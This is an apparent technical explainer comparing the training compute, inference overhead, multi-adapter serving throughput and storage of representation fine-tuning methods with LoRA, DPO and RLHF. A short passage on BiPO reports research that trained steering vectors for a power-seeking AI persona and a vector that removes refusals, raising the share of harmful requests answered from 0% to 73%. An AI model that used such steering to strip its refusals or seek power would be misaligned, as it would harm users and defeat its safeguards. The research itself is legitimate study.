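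The 30-second run was short mainly because it used so little data. It trained on five examples for 100 epochs, which is 500 passes over individual examples. The commonsense experiments trained on about 170,000 examples for 6 epochs, which is a little over a million passes, or roughly 2,000 times as many. Placing the only edit halfway through the model would have saved about a quarter of the arithmetic compared with LoRA on all layers, but using LoRA on only the second half would have saved about as much.

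None of the independent timing studies described above includes LoReFT or DiReFT. The closest method they cover is SSF, which was slower per step than LoRA in both studies that timed it, by 23% on ViT-B/16 and 3% on the smallest Segment Anything model. LoReFT makes far fewer edits than SSF, so it may well match LoRA's speed. Testing this directly would require running LoReFT and LoRA on the same GPU, with the same data and number of steps.

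## What does representation fine-tuning cost when the model is used?

For a single adapted model, LoReFT adds slightly more inference overhead than LoRA, even with 27 times fewer trainable parameters. An engineer can merge a LoRA into the model's weights, which removes its overhead, but can't merge a LoReFT edit. When one server runs many adapters at once, LoRA usually has to stay unmerged too, and throughput depends mainly on whether the adapters act on generated tokens or only on the prompt. Having fewer parameters most clearly reduces the storage each adapter needs.

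### Why a LoReFT edit can't be merged

A LoReFT edit multiplies h by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so it looks as if it should merge. Collecting the terms of h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) gives

Mh + c, with M = I + Rᵀ(W − R) and c = Rᵀb

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If a single weight matrix V produced h from an input x, an engineer could replace V with MV, add c as a bias, and get the same result at no extra cost.

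But h is the residual stream, so it also contains what earlier layers added. Suppose earlier layers contributed 2 to one coordinate and the feed-forward part adds 3. An edit that doubles the sum gives 10. Doubling the feed-forward weights gives only 2 + 6 = 8, because the 2 doesn't pass through those weights. Changing the earlier layers as well would alter the input to the layers in between.

Moving M forward into the matrices that are applied to the stream next doesn't work either. A Transformer normalizes each vector before applying those matrices, dividing it by a measure of its size. M generally changes that size by a different amount for each token, so no fixed matrix can reproduce the effect.

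LoReFT also normally edits only some prompt tokens. A weight matrix acts on every token, so an edit that applied only to selected tokens couldn't be merged into the matrix, even if it changed only that matrix's output.

RED avoids both problems. Wu, Liu and colleagues apply it to the output of each feed-forward part, before that output joins the stream, and they apply it to every token. If V is the last matrix in the feed-forward part and z is its input, the edit is

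s ⊙ (Vz) + b = (SV)z + b

where S is a diagonal matrix with the scales s on its diagonal. Multiplying each row of V by its scale therefore merges the scaling exactly. LLaMA models have no bias vector at this point, so the engineer has to add one. That costs 4,096 additions per token in each layer, compared with about 45 million multiplications for V itself.

In the version of RED that acts on the whole residual sum, only the bias can be merged, since adding b to the sum is the same as adding it to the feed-forward output. Without the scales, this version would be fully mergeable, and its accuracy might not be much lower. In an ablation of the original RED on three GLUE tasks, Wu, Liu and colleagues found that removing the scales lowered the average score from 82.4 to 81.1, while removing the biases lowered it to 70.0.

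| Method | What it edits | Tokens edited | Can it merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Output of a weight matrix | All | Yes |
| RED, original version | Output of the feed-forward part | All | Yes, with an added bias |
| RED on the whole residual sum | Residual stream | All | Only the bias |
| DiReFT on every token | Residual stream | All | Only the constant part |
| LoReFT | Residual stream | Selected prompt tokens | No |

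### Editing only the prompt

A language model answers a request in two phases. It first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). In both phases, the attention mechanism in each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to get information from that token. The server stores these vectors in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

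With the key-value cache, LoReFT can edit the prompt once and still affect the whole answer. If LoReFT edits the last prompt token at layer 15, all later layers compute that token's keys and values from the edited vector. The server caches them, and each generated token can attend to them. During decoding, the model performs the same operations as it would without LoReFT.

The edits add little arithmetic in either phase. With W − R computed in advance, a rank-8 edit to one LLaMA-7B token at one layer takes about 131,000 operations. Editing 22 prompt tokens at all 32 layers takes about 92 million, or 0.7% of the roughly 13.5 billion operations the frozen model needs to process one token. Editing every token would add 0.03% to the arithmetic, but the GPU would have to run the extra steps for each token of the answer.

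### Measured overhead for one model

*ReFT* includes a timing test on LLaMA-7B. The researchers attached untrained LoReFT edits, since training doesn't affect speed, and had the model generate 256 tokens from prompts of various lengths. They compared its generation time with that of the unmodified model, which would take as long as a model with LoRA merged in.

They varied one setting at a time:

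- **Rank:** 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32, with one edit at layer 15 on the last prompt token.
- **Number of layers:** 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, at rank 8 on the last prompt token.
- **Number of positions:** the last 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 prompt tokens, at rank 8 and layer 15.

Higher ranks and more layers both increased the overhead. Rank-8 edits at ten layers added about 0.05 seconds to the whole generation.

That is a small share of the total time. The GPU has to read 13.5 GB of weights for each generated token, which would take at least 1.7 seconds for 256 tokens on an 80 GB A100, the fastest GPU used in *ReFT*. The overhead is therefore at most about 3%, and probably less, because real systems take longer than this theoretical minimum.

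The 0.05-second delay is still far longer than the arithmetic requires. The ten edits take about 1.3 million operations, which a GPU can do in much less than a millisecond. Most of the delay probably comes from the software that inserts the edits into the running model. If that software calls a function at each edited layer on every decoding step, even when there is nothing to edit, the ten layers would need 2,560 calls. At 20 microseconds each, they would account for the whole delay. A more efficient implementation could avoid much of it.

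The test didn't cover the setting that *ReFT* used for reasoning tasks, which edits several tokens at all 32 layers. If the overhead grows in proportion to the number of layers, it would be about 0.16 seconds. That is still modest, but a merged LoRA adds no overhead at any rank.

### Why serving many adapters is harder

Merging works less well when users share a server but need different adapters. The server can process their requests together only if they all use the same base weights, and merging one user's LoRA would change the model for everyone else. For a 7B model, each user's merged copy would take 13.5 GB. A server can also merge and unmerge adapters as requests arrive, but Lanpouthakoun and colleagues note that doing this naively lowers throughput and increases delays.

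Servers with many adapters therefore usually keep LoRA unmerged and compute Wx + BAx, with a different A and B for each user. Ordinary batched multiplication applies one matrix to every request, so engineers wrote special GPU routines. The best known come from Punica, a system for serving many LoRAs. S-LoRA keeps most adapters in main memory and moves them to the GPU when needed.

The time these extra multiplications add depends on how many operations the GPU performs for each byte it moves, a ratio called arithmetic intensity. On an NVIDIA H100 in 16-bit precision, the break-even point is about 295 operations per byte. Work is memory-bound below that point, because the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data, and compute-bound above it, where computation is the limit.

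For LoRA's first multiplication, Ax, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues give the intensity as

2bdr / 2(bd + dr + br) = 1 / (1/r + 1/b + 1/d)

where b is the number of tokens processed together, d is the width of the vectors and r is the rank. The numerator counts one multiplication and one addition for each entry of A and each token. The denominator counts the bytes for the inputs, the matrix and the outputs, at two bytes per number. The first half of a DiReFT edit has the same intensity. Replacing r with 4,096 gives the intensity for a square matrix in the frozen model.

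| Tokens sharing the same matrix | Frozen 4096 × 4096 matrix | Rank-8 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 31.5 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 672 | 7.9 |

A 1,000-token prompt is well above the frozen model's break-even point, so prefill is compute-bound. Decode processes one new token per request at each step, so it is memory-bound. Batching 32 requests helps because the GPU reads each frozen matrix once and uses it for 32 tokens. But if each request has its own adapter, the GPU still reads each adapter for just one token.

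Adapters add less overhead in prefill than in decode because they run less often. The formula alone doesn't show this, because intensity can never exceed r, which makes a rank-8 adapter memory-bound in both phases. In prefill, the GPU can apply the adapter to the whole prompt in one pass, alongside a large amount of other work. In decode, it has to apply the adapter again for every generated token, so a 1,000-token answer requires about 1,000 passes.

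### Throughput with prefill-only adapters

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested how much a server gains by applying adapters only during prefill. They added support for ReFT and prefill-only LoRA to vLLM, a widely used serving engine, and compared both with vLLM's ordinary LoRA, which acts on every token. They used rank 1 for LoRA and rank 8 for DiReFT, so the two have roughly equal parameter counts on Llama 3.1 8B if LoRA covers the same matrices as in the paper's training runs.

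The test followed a benchmark from Punica. The server received 1,000 requests and processed up to 32 at a time. In the main version, each request used an adapter chosen at random with equal probability. The adapters had random weights and the prompts were random tokens, so the test measured only speed.

Prefill-only DiReFT stayed close to the base model's throughput with up to 32 adapters held on one H100. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's throughput was 3,606 tokens per second. DiReFT was 1.93 times as fast as ordinary LoRA, so LoRA must have run at about half the base model's speed. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, DiReFT was 2.08 times as fast as LoRA.

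In a larger test, the server handled up to 512 adapters, with at most 32 on the GPU at once and the others in main memory.

| Model | Ordinary LoRA | Prefill-only LoRA | Prefill-only DiReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, one H100 | 1 | 1.63 | 2.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one H100 | 1 | 1.83 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, four H100s | 1 | 1.87 | 1.90 |

The two LoRA columns have the same parameters. On the 70B model, skipping the adapter during decode raised LoRA's throughput by 87%, and switching to DiReFT raised it by only another 2%, so nearly all of the gain came from applying the adapter only during prefill. The method matters more on small models. On Qwen 0.5B, prefill-only DiReFT was 47% faster than prefill-only LoRA, even though LoRA used vLLM's special GPU routines and DiReFT used none.

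Much of ordinary LoRA's slowdown probably comes from running many tiny operations. LoRA on seven matrices in 32 layers adds 448 small multiplications to each decoding step, although an engine can group some of them. DiReFT on every token would add 64. The size of the adapters can't explain the slowdown. A rank-1 LoRA for the 8B model takes about 5 MB, so reading 32 of them adds 0.17 GB, or 1%, to the 16 GB of base weights that the GPU reads on each decoding step. The benchmark set vLLM's maximum LoRA rank to 8 even for rank-1 adapters, but if vLLM padded each adapter to that size, the extra reading would still be only about 8%.

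Lanpouthakoun and colleagues also ran DiReFT on every token. They report that prefill-only adapters maintained throughput better than all-token ones as the number of adapters grew, but they show the all-token DiReFT result only in a graph, without giving the number. The figures of 1.9 and above are for prefill-only DiReFT. This leaves a gap in the case for ReFT, because the all-token version was the one that came close to LoRA's accuracy at equal parameter counts.

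The benchmark also favours prefill-only adapters because its prompts are short. According to the published distribution, the median prompt has about 17 tokens and the average answer has about 1,000. Prompts make up about 2% of all tokens, so a prefill-only adapter is applied to very few of them. The gain would be smaller for tasks with long prompts and short answers, such as classifying documents.

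### What prefill-only adapters give up

The extra speed comes with some loss of accuracy. Across the reinforcement-learning tests in *PreFT*, prefill-only adapters scored 2.0 points lower on average than all-token ones. The gap was larger on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B. At rank 8, with the best learning rate for each version, LoRA fell from 73.3% to 62.2% and DiReFT from 66.9% to 60.1%. The researchers couldn't explain why GSM8K was affected so much more than the other tasks.

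After supervised training on Tülu-3, prefill-only adapters scored higher than all-token ones in five of eight comparisons on Llama 3.2 1B. On the 8B model, they scored lower in seven of eight, by up to 3.4 points. The test that found no significant difference pooled the two models.

The abstract of *PreFT* suggests that raising the rank can compensate for the higher held-out loss of prefill-only adapters. The detailed results for the instruction-tuned 8B model only partly support this, because a higher rank narrows the gap with all-token adapters but may not close it. Prefill-only LoRA at rank 64 still had a higher loss (0.629) than all-token LoRA at rank 1 (0.624), and prefill-only DiReFT needed rank 256 to match all-token DiReFT at rank 2.

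Prefill-only DiReFT wrote far too much in the writing tests described earlier, which hurts efficiency as well as quality. At rank 128, it averaged at least 7,000 words even on tasks that asked for fewer than 500. An adapter that doubles the tokens per second but writes 14 times as many tokens needs more computing time for each request. The throughput benchmark doesn't capture this because it fixes the length of every answer in advance. Prefill-only LoRA didn't have this problem, so it may be the safer choice for long text.

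Prefill-only adapters also prevent different users from sharing cached prompts. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, and a server can save time by computing the keys and values for that text once, which is called prefix caching. An adapter that changes the shared tokens also changes their keys and values, so each adapter needs its own cached version. Ordinary LoRA has the same limitation. The benchmark turned prefix caching off for every method, so its ratios don't include any effect of caching.

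The original LoReFT could avoid much of this limitation by editing only the last few prompt tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, earlier tokens don't depend on later ones, so everything before the first edited token would keep the base model's keys and values, and all users could share that part of the cache. LoReFT usually edits the start of the prompt too, which would prevent this sharing. The DiReFT in *PreFT* also prevents it because it edits the whole prompt.

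### Storage and transfer

A smaller parameter count reduces storage proportionally. The table gives the space needed for 1,000 LLaMA-7B adapters at two bytes per parameter, and the time to copy one adapter from main memory to the GPU at 25 GB per second, a realistic speed for current servers.

| Adapter for LLaMA-7B | Size of one | Size of 1,000 | Time to copy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, five matrices per layer | 112 MB | 112 GB | 4.5 ms |
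| LoReFT, rank 8, all layers | 4.2 MB | 4.2 GB | 0.17 ms |
| LoRA, rank 1, the same five matrices | 3.5 MB | 3.5 GB | 0.14 ms |
| LoReFT, rank 4, four layers, two edits each | 0.5 MB | 0.5 GB | 0.02 ms |

For 1,000 adapters, LoReFT needs 108 GB less storage than the published rank-32 LoRA baseline, which takes 112 GB. Storing 1,000 fully fine-tuned copies of the model would take 13.5 TB, so even LoRA reduces storage by more than 99%. An ordinary disk can hold 112 GB, so the difference between LoRA and LoReFT becomes substantial only for a service with very many users. A million adapters would take 112 TB with LoRA and 4.2 TB with LoReFT.

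GPU memory is scarcer than disk space. Holding 32 of the large (rank-32) LoRAs on the GPU takes 3.6 GB, compared with 0.13 GB for 32 LoReFT adapters. The server could use the difference for its KV cache, which takes about 0.5 MB per token on this model. Each of these LoRAs takes as much memory as the cache for 214 tokens, and each LoReFT adapter takes as much as the cache for 8.

Smaller files also help when adapters have to move often. If a request needs an adapter that isn't on the GPU, the server has to copy it there before processing the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the training program has to send an updated adapter to the serving engine after each step, and Lanpouthakoun and colleagues built a way to do this without restarting the engine. Even small transfers have fixed delays, so waiting times are likely to differ by less than the 27-fold difference in size.

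Rank-1 LoRA takes slightly less space than rank-8 LoReFT, so an operator mainly concerned with storage could choose whichever is more accurate for the task. LoReFT's smallest setting is about seven times smaller still, though LoRA can also be made smaller.

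## What does it cost to align a model through its hidden states, compared with DPO and RLHF?

Editing hidden states doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed for alignment. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether it trains a LoRA or a ReFT adapter. Some hidden-state methods use more compute than DPO because they train one or two whole models before producing the final small adapter.

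### Objectives and adapters

Comparing ReFT with DPO mixes two decisions. DPO and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) are training objectives, which define what counts as a better output. LoRA and ReFT are choices of which parameters to train. An engineer can combine either objective with either adapter, and *ReFT* describes its methods as drop-in replacements for other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods.

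The instruction-tuning runs in *ReFT* used supervised training on UltraFeedback's highly rated responses rather than DPO or RLHF, so LoReFT's AlpacaEval win rate doesn't show how it compares with DPO.

### What each objective requires

Supervised training on preferred responses is the simplest of the three methods. It uses each prompt with its preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Each training step takes one forward and one backward pass per example.

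DPO uses both responses. It starts from a formula for the best possible model under a reward r, given a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives it as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is a response, β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so training doesn't need a separate reward model. The loss for a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ is

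−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

where π is the model in training, called the policy, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the policy starts out identical to the reference, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowering that of the rejected one by 5 reduces the loss to 0.31.

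The formula contains four probabilities, so each preference pair takes four forward passes, two through the policy and two through the reference. Only the policy needs backward passes, one for each response.

RLHF usually relies on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, engineers first use the preference data to train a reward model, then use that model to train the policy and a value function. A PPO step involves four models:

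- The policy generates a response to each prompt.
- The reward model scores the response.
- The reference model provides the probabilities for a penalty on moving too far from the original.
- The value model predicts the expected reward, so that training can reinforce responses that did better than predicted.

PPO then updates both the policy and the value model. The table estimates the memory needed for full fine-tuning, excluding activations, if every model is the size of LLaMA-7B. The estimates use 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one.

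| Objective | Models in use | Passes | Estimated memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, preferred responses only | Policy | 1 forward, 1 backward per pair | 108 GB |
| DPO | Policy, reference | 4 forward, 2 backward per pair | 121 GB |
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, value, reference, reward | Sampling, then passes through all four models and updates to two | 243 GB |

PPO also takes more arithmetic. With N parameters in each model, sampling takes about 2N operations per token, scoring by the other three models takes 6N, and updating the policy and value model takes 12N. The total is about 20N, compared with 8N per response token for DPO with full fine-tuning. This estimate excludes training the reward model. Sampling also takes longer than you would expect from its operation count, because the GPU generates tokens one at a time. PPO still needs to sample responses when it trains fewer parameters.

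*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reports that the method performs as well as or better than PPO-based methods with almost no hyperparameter tuning. Most of the saving over RLHF therefore comes from changing the objective, so engineers can get it with any adapter or none.

### One frozen model can also be the reference

DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model when it trains a detachable adapter on a frozen model, because switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model. This saves 13.5 GB of memory for a 7B model.

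The saving is 13.5 GB regardless of the adapter's size, whether it is the 56-million-parameter LoRA in *ReFT*, a 2-million-parameter LoReFT or a single vector of 4,096 numbers. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that their steering method needs only one model, while DPO needs a policy and a reference. This is true of DPO with full fine-tuning, but DPO with LoRA also needs only one model.

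The trained model and the reference model can share one set of weights only if the adapter starts from the reference model. If an engineer merges a LoRA into the weights and then trains a second LoRA with DPO, the merged model becomes the reference, and switching off the second LoRA recovers that reference. If the reference is some other model, the GPU has to hold both sets of weights.

Full fine-tuning can also avoid the second copy of the model. DPO's reference model never changes, so an engineer can run it once over the data and store two log-probabilities per pair, which takes about 80 KB for 10,000 pairs. This also saves compute when training for several epochs, because the reference passes aren't repeated. PPO can't precompute its reference probabilities, because the policy keeps generating new responses.

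Adapters could reduce PPO's memory much further. If the policy, value model and reward model are all adapters on one frozen base, with small output heads where needed, the four models share 13.5 GB of weights instead of needing 243 GB. Replacing LoRA with ReFT would save less than 1 GB more per trained adapter.

### LoRRA and RAHF

LoRRA, described earlier, trains a LoRA towards target hidden states, and RAHF builds on it. Both methods align a model through its representations but keep only a LoRA at the end.

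LoRRA doesn't train a separate model first. For each example, the procedure in *Representation Engineering* runs three forward passes through the frozen model, one for each template, then one forward and one backward pass with the LoRA attached. All five passes use the same copy of the model's weights.

The extraction passes are worth running during training because they would otherwise be repeated at inference. Computing the contrast between two prompts for every request raised LLaMA-2-Chat 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 31.0% to 47.9%, but took more than three times the usual compute. LoRRA reached 42.3% with negligible inference overhead. It can use a fixed direction extracted once from a small set of examples, typically 5 to 128, which would cut the passes through the frozen model from three to one.

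LoRRA relies on concepts the model already represents, such as honesty, and doesn't learn from human preferences. RAHF (representation alignment from human feedback) adds a stage that teaches the model those preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of RAHF, both tested mainly on LLaMA-2 7B.

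RAHF-Dual uses ordinary supervised learning to train two models, one on the preferred responses and the other on the rejected ones. RAHF-SCIT trains one model to write preferred responses when told to be a good assistant and rejected responses when told to be a bad one. Its loss compares the probability of each response under the matching instruction with its probability under the opposite one, so each pair of responses takes four forward and four backward passes.

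The rest of the procedure closely follows LoRRA, with a "good" and a "bad" instruction in place of its two opposed templates. RAHF-Dual runs the "good" version of each example through the model trained on preferred responses and the "bad" version through the other, while RAHF-SCIT runs both through its single model. The researchers record the hidden states at alternate layers, from layer 10 to around layer 20. They add five times the difference between the two versions' hidden states to those of the base model, and train a rank-8 LoRA to match the result. Like LoRRA, this takes four forward passes and one backward pass per example.

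The researchers keep only the LoRA adapter. For RAHF-Dual, they trained it for 2,500 steps with 8 examples per step, using only the first 64 tokens of each response because the instruction's influence weakens later in the text. For RAHF-SCIT, they trained it for 500 steps with 16 examples per step.

### A ledger for 10,000 preference pairs

The next table estimates the resources DPO and RAHF would need on the same data. The estimates assume a 7B model, one pass through 10,000 pairs in each stage, and one response per pair when fitting RAHF's LoRA. Both LoRAs have rank 8 on two square attention matrices in each layer, and LoReFT has rank 8 at all 32 layers. RAHF's first stage uses full fine-tuning, which the published experiments also appear to have used.

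| Estimates | DPO with LoRA | DPO with LoReFT | RAHF-Dual | RAHF-SCIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Backward passes | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Arithmetic, relative to DPO with LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Copies of the weights needed to fit the adapter | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Peak memory without activations | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 108 GB | 108 GB |
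| Parameters trained in total | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 13.5 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Parameters kept | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |

The two DPO columns differ only in the size of the adapter. LoReFT halves the parameter count, which saves about 4 MB of storage and about 0.03 GB of peak memory, but the passes are the same. LoReFT may also save activation memory here too.

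RAHF's finished adapter has as few parameters as one trained by DPO with LoRA, but these are only about 0.03% of the parameters that RAHF-Dual trains. Comparing the methods by the size of the finished adapter would therefore miss nearly all of the training RAHF requires.

DPO would take about 46 minutes of GPU time and RAHF-Dual about 84 minutes, assuming 512 tokens per pass and 150 trillion operations per second, a realistic rate for an A100. RAHF's first stage would need more than one GPU, because its 108 GB wouldn't fit on an 80 GB card.

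Several choices would narrow the gap:

- **Training the first-stage models with LoRA.** Nothing in RAHF requires full fine-tuning at this point. All the models could then share one frozen base, and RAHF-Dual's arithmetic would fall to 1.5 times DPO's.
- **Stopping the fitting passes early.** RAHF's loss uses hidden states only up to about layer 20, so the GPU could skip the last 12 layers when fitting the LoRA. With full fine-tuning in the first stage, this would also bring RAHF-Dual to about 1.5 times DPO's arithmetic.
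- **Counting DPO's preparation.** DPO often starts from a model already trained on preferred responses. Liu and colleagues used such a model, the preferred one from RAHF-Dual, as the reference in their own DPO run. Including one epoch of that training makes RAHF-Dual about 1.2 times as expensive as DPO.

An engineer could also extract RAHF's targets in advance and then remove the extra models from memory. With five target layers and 16-bit numbers, each token's targets take 41 KB. The targets for RAHF-Dual's 20,000 examples, at 64 tokens each, would take about 52 GB of disk space.

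Liu and colleagues describe RAHF as computationally efficient because it needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. That is plausible compared with PPO, but DPO also needs neither, and by this estimate it takes less arithmetic than RAHF. The paper's experimental details list steps and batch sizes rather than GPU hours, so they aren't enough to determine whether RAHF or DPO uses less compute.

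### What RAHF's extra training bought

RAHF could still be worthwhile if it produced a better model. Liu and colleagues tested it against other methods on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-turn questions out of 10.

| LLaMA-2 7B | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench, both turns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, preferred responses | 73.48% | 4.77 |
| RLHF with PPO | 44.69% | 4.78 |
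| DPO with LoRA | 83.68% | 5.68 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98% | 5.74 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44% | 5.51 |

RAHF-SCIT and RAHF-Dual both beat DPO by 3 to 4 points on AlpacaEval, but on MT-Bench RAHF-Dual was about level with DPO and RAHF-SCIT was slightly behind. Human raters preferred RAHF-SCIT in 41% of comparisons with DPO, preferred DPO in 21%, and rated the rest as ties. For RAHF-Dual, they preferred it in 35% and DPO in 22%. On Mistral-7B, RAHF-Dual had a clearer lead, scoring 6.06 on MT-Bench to DPO's 5.18.

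RAHF was trained on more data than DPO, so some of its lead may come from the additional examples. The researchers trained DPO on one part of UltraFeedback. They used the same part for RAHF's first stage and another part to fit the LoRA. The PPO result is also a weak basis for judging RLHF, because PPO scored 29 points below plain supervised training on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the reward model or the PPO settings worked badly.

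In an ablation, the compute-heavy first stage, which trains preliminary models to learn preferences, improved MT-Bench scores. LoRRA, which skips this stage, scored 4.41. A version of LoRRA that used the preferred responses but still trained no preliminary models scored 5.22, which is better than ordinary supervised training but 0.5 points below RAHF-Dual, which includes the first stage.

RAHF also adds settings to tune. The researchers multiplied the difference vector by 5. RAHF-Dual's AlpacaEval score fell to 73.74% with a multiplier of 1 and to 70.67% with a multiplier of 10, and moving the target layers to 20–30 lowered it to 26.93%. These drops are several times larger than its lead over DPO. Each trial would require repeating the fitting stage, but not retraining the preliminary models.

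### BiPO and the cost of training one vector

BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization), from Cao and colleagues, trains a single vector v with a DPO-style loss. The policy is the frozen model with v added to every token's hidden state at one layer, and the reference is the same model without v. For each batch, the method randomly chooses whether to add or subtract v, and trains v to make the target behaviour more likely when added and the opposite behaviour more likely when subtracted. A user can later change the strength or direction of the effect by multiplying v by a constant, without further training.

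BiPO trains no preliminary model and extracts no target activations. On Llama-2 7B Chat, it learns a vector of 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained this vector at layer 15, about halfway through the model, so the backward pass covers only the upper half. The vector also leaves the lower layers unchanged, so the policy and reference could share those computations. For a model with N parameters, BiPO takes an estimated 10N operations for each token position in a preference pair, or 8N with sharing, compared with 12N for DPO with LoRA.

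Training for more epochs can cancel this saving. For AI personas, including one that seeks power, Cao and colleagues trained the BiPO vector for 20 epochs. For comparison, they trained a rank-8 LoRA with DPO for 2 epochs. If both runs used all 642 power-seeking examples, BiPO did roughly seven to eight times as much arithmetic, even though a LoRA on two attention matrices per layer would have about 1,000 times as many parameters as the vector. The vector may not need 20 epochs, since its effect levelled off during training and the one for Mistral 7B was trained for only 5.

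In that comparison, the vector gave a wider range of control than the LoRA, which couldn't be strengthened, weakened or reversed in the same way. But the researchers trained the vector in both directions and the LoRA in only one. Because the objective differed as well as the adapter, the result doesn't show that a LoRA is incapable of such control.

The size of the vector also doesn't reflect the work of preparing data. To train a vector that controls refusals, Cao and colleagues first fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2 to answer harmful requests, then used its answers as examples. Adding the resulting vector raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to 73%, and subtracting it lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 16% to 0%.

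Finding a suitable layer takes further runs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to make Llama 3.1 models seek or avoid a relationship with the user. In their search, the researchers trained 32 vectors across nine layers of the 70B model and seven of the 8B model, and tested each vector at 10, 15 and 20 epochs.

### RePS: separating the objective from the adapter

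Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, provide a more informative comparison because they tested each of three objectives with each of three kinds of trained component. Their own objective, RePS (reference-free preference steering), is a preference loss that drops the penalty BiPO uses to keep the steered model close to the original. They argue that this penalty hinders training when the original model would almost never produce the desired behaviour.

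Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) takes more passes per pair than DPO. It makes the steered response more likely when the edit is on, and the original response more likely when the edit is reversed or removes the vector's direction from the hidden state. Each pair therefore takes four forward and four backward passes through the edited model. Although RePS is called reference-free, its loss also uses two probabilities from the unedited model, as a weight that gives unlikely responses more emphasis. The two passes that compute these probabilities need to run only once.

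Training takes little compute in absolute terms because the datasets are small. Training on one concept's 72 pairs took about 5 to 8 minutes, so the 500 concepts in one AxBench set would take 42 to 67 GPU hours, assuming one GPU per concept.

The scores below are on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. The vector is applied at one layer. LoRA and LoReFT have rank 4 at four layers, so LoReFT has 32 times as many parameters as the vector.

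| Trained component | Objective | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | BiPO | 0.173 | 0.217 | not run |
| | Supervised | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 |
| | RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 |
| LoRA | BiPO | 0.156 | 0.209 | not run |
| | Supervised | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.943 |
| | RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 |
| LoReFT | BiPO | 0.067 | 0.075 | not run |
| | Supervised | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.714 |
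| | RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 |
| None, prompting only | None | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 |

On the Gemma-2 models, replacing BiPO with RePS improved the scores of every component, and by far more than switching components did. On the 12B model, scores depended heavily on the component but little on whether it was trained with supervision or RePS. LoReFT was best on the smallest model and worst on the 12B model. Knowing only that a method edits hidden states, or only that it uses preference training, is therefore not enough to predict its score.

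LoReFT's decline may be partly due to where it intervenes. It edits only ten prompt tokens, while the vector also acts on every generated token, and the Gemma-3 tests allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. Poor tuning is another possible cause. On Gemma-3 27B, LoReFT scored 0.129 with supervised training and 0.436 with RePS, and the researchers write that reasonable performance would have required an impractical number of tuning runs.

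The researchers tuned each combination of component and objective with 72 runs on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models, about 1,000 runs in total, and scored each setting on three concepts. If every concept took 5 to 8 minutes, tuning used 250 to 400 GPU hours, about six times as much as training the final vectors for 500 concepts. A user who adopts the published settings avoids most of this tuning.

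These results concern adding a named concept to an answer, which is much narrower than making a model generally helpful or harmless. Wehner and colleagues compare a wider range of hidden-state methods and record whether each needs labelled data and compute-intensive optimization, but not how many GPU hours it takes. A direct test of general alignment would train LoRA and LoReFT with DPO on the same preference pairs, give each the same tuning budget, and report both GPU time and answer quality.

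## Is trainable-parameter count a meaningful measure for comparing alignment methods?

Trainable-parameter count is a good measure of how much storage an adapter needs, and researchers can use it to study how much a model has to learn for a task. It is a poor measure of compute, because cutting the count by a factor of hundreds can leave the amount of computation nearly unchanged. It is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, because training a few thousand parameters can bring out behaviour already encoded in the frozen weights.

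### What the count measures well

A researcher can calculate a method's trainable-parameter count from its formula and the model's dimensions without running anything. Researchers with different hardware will get the same number, provided they include the same parameters. Timings are much harder to reproduce because, as *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab et al., 2021) points out, speed depends on the hardware, the software framework and even the programmer's skill.

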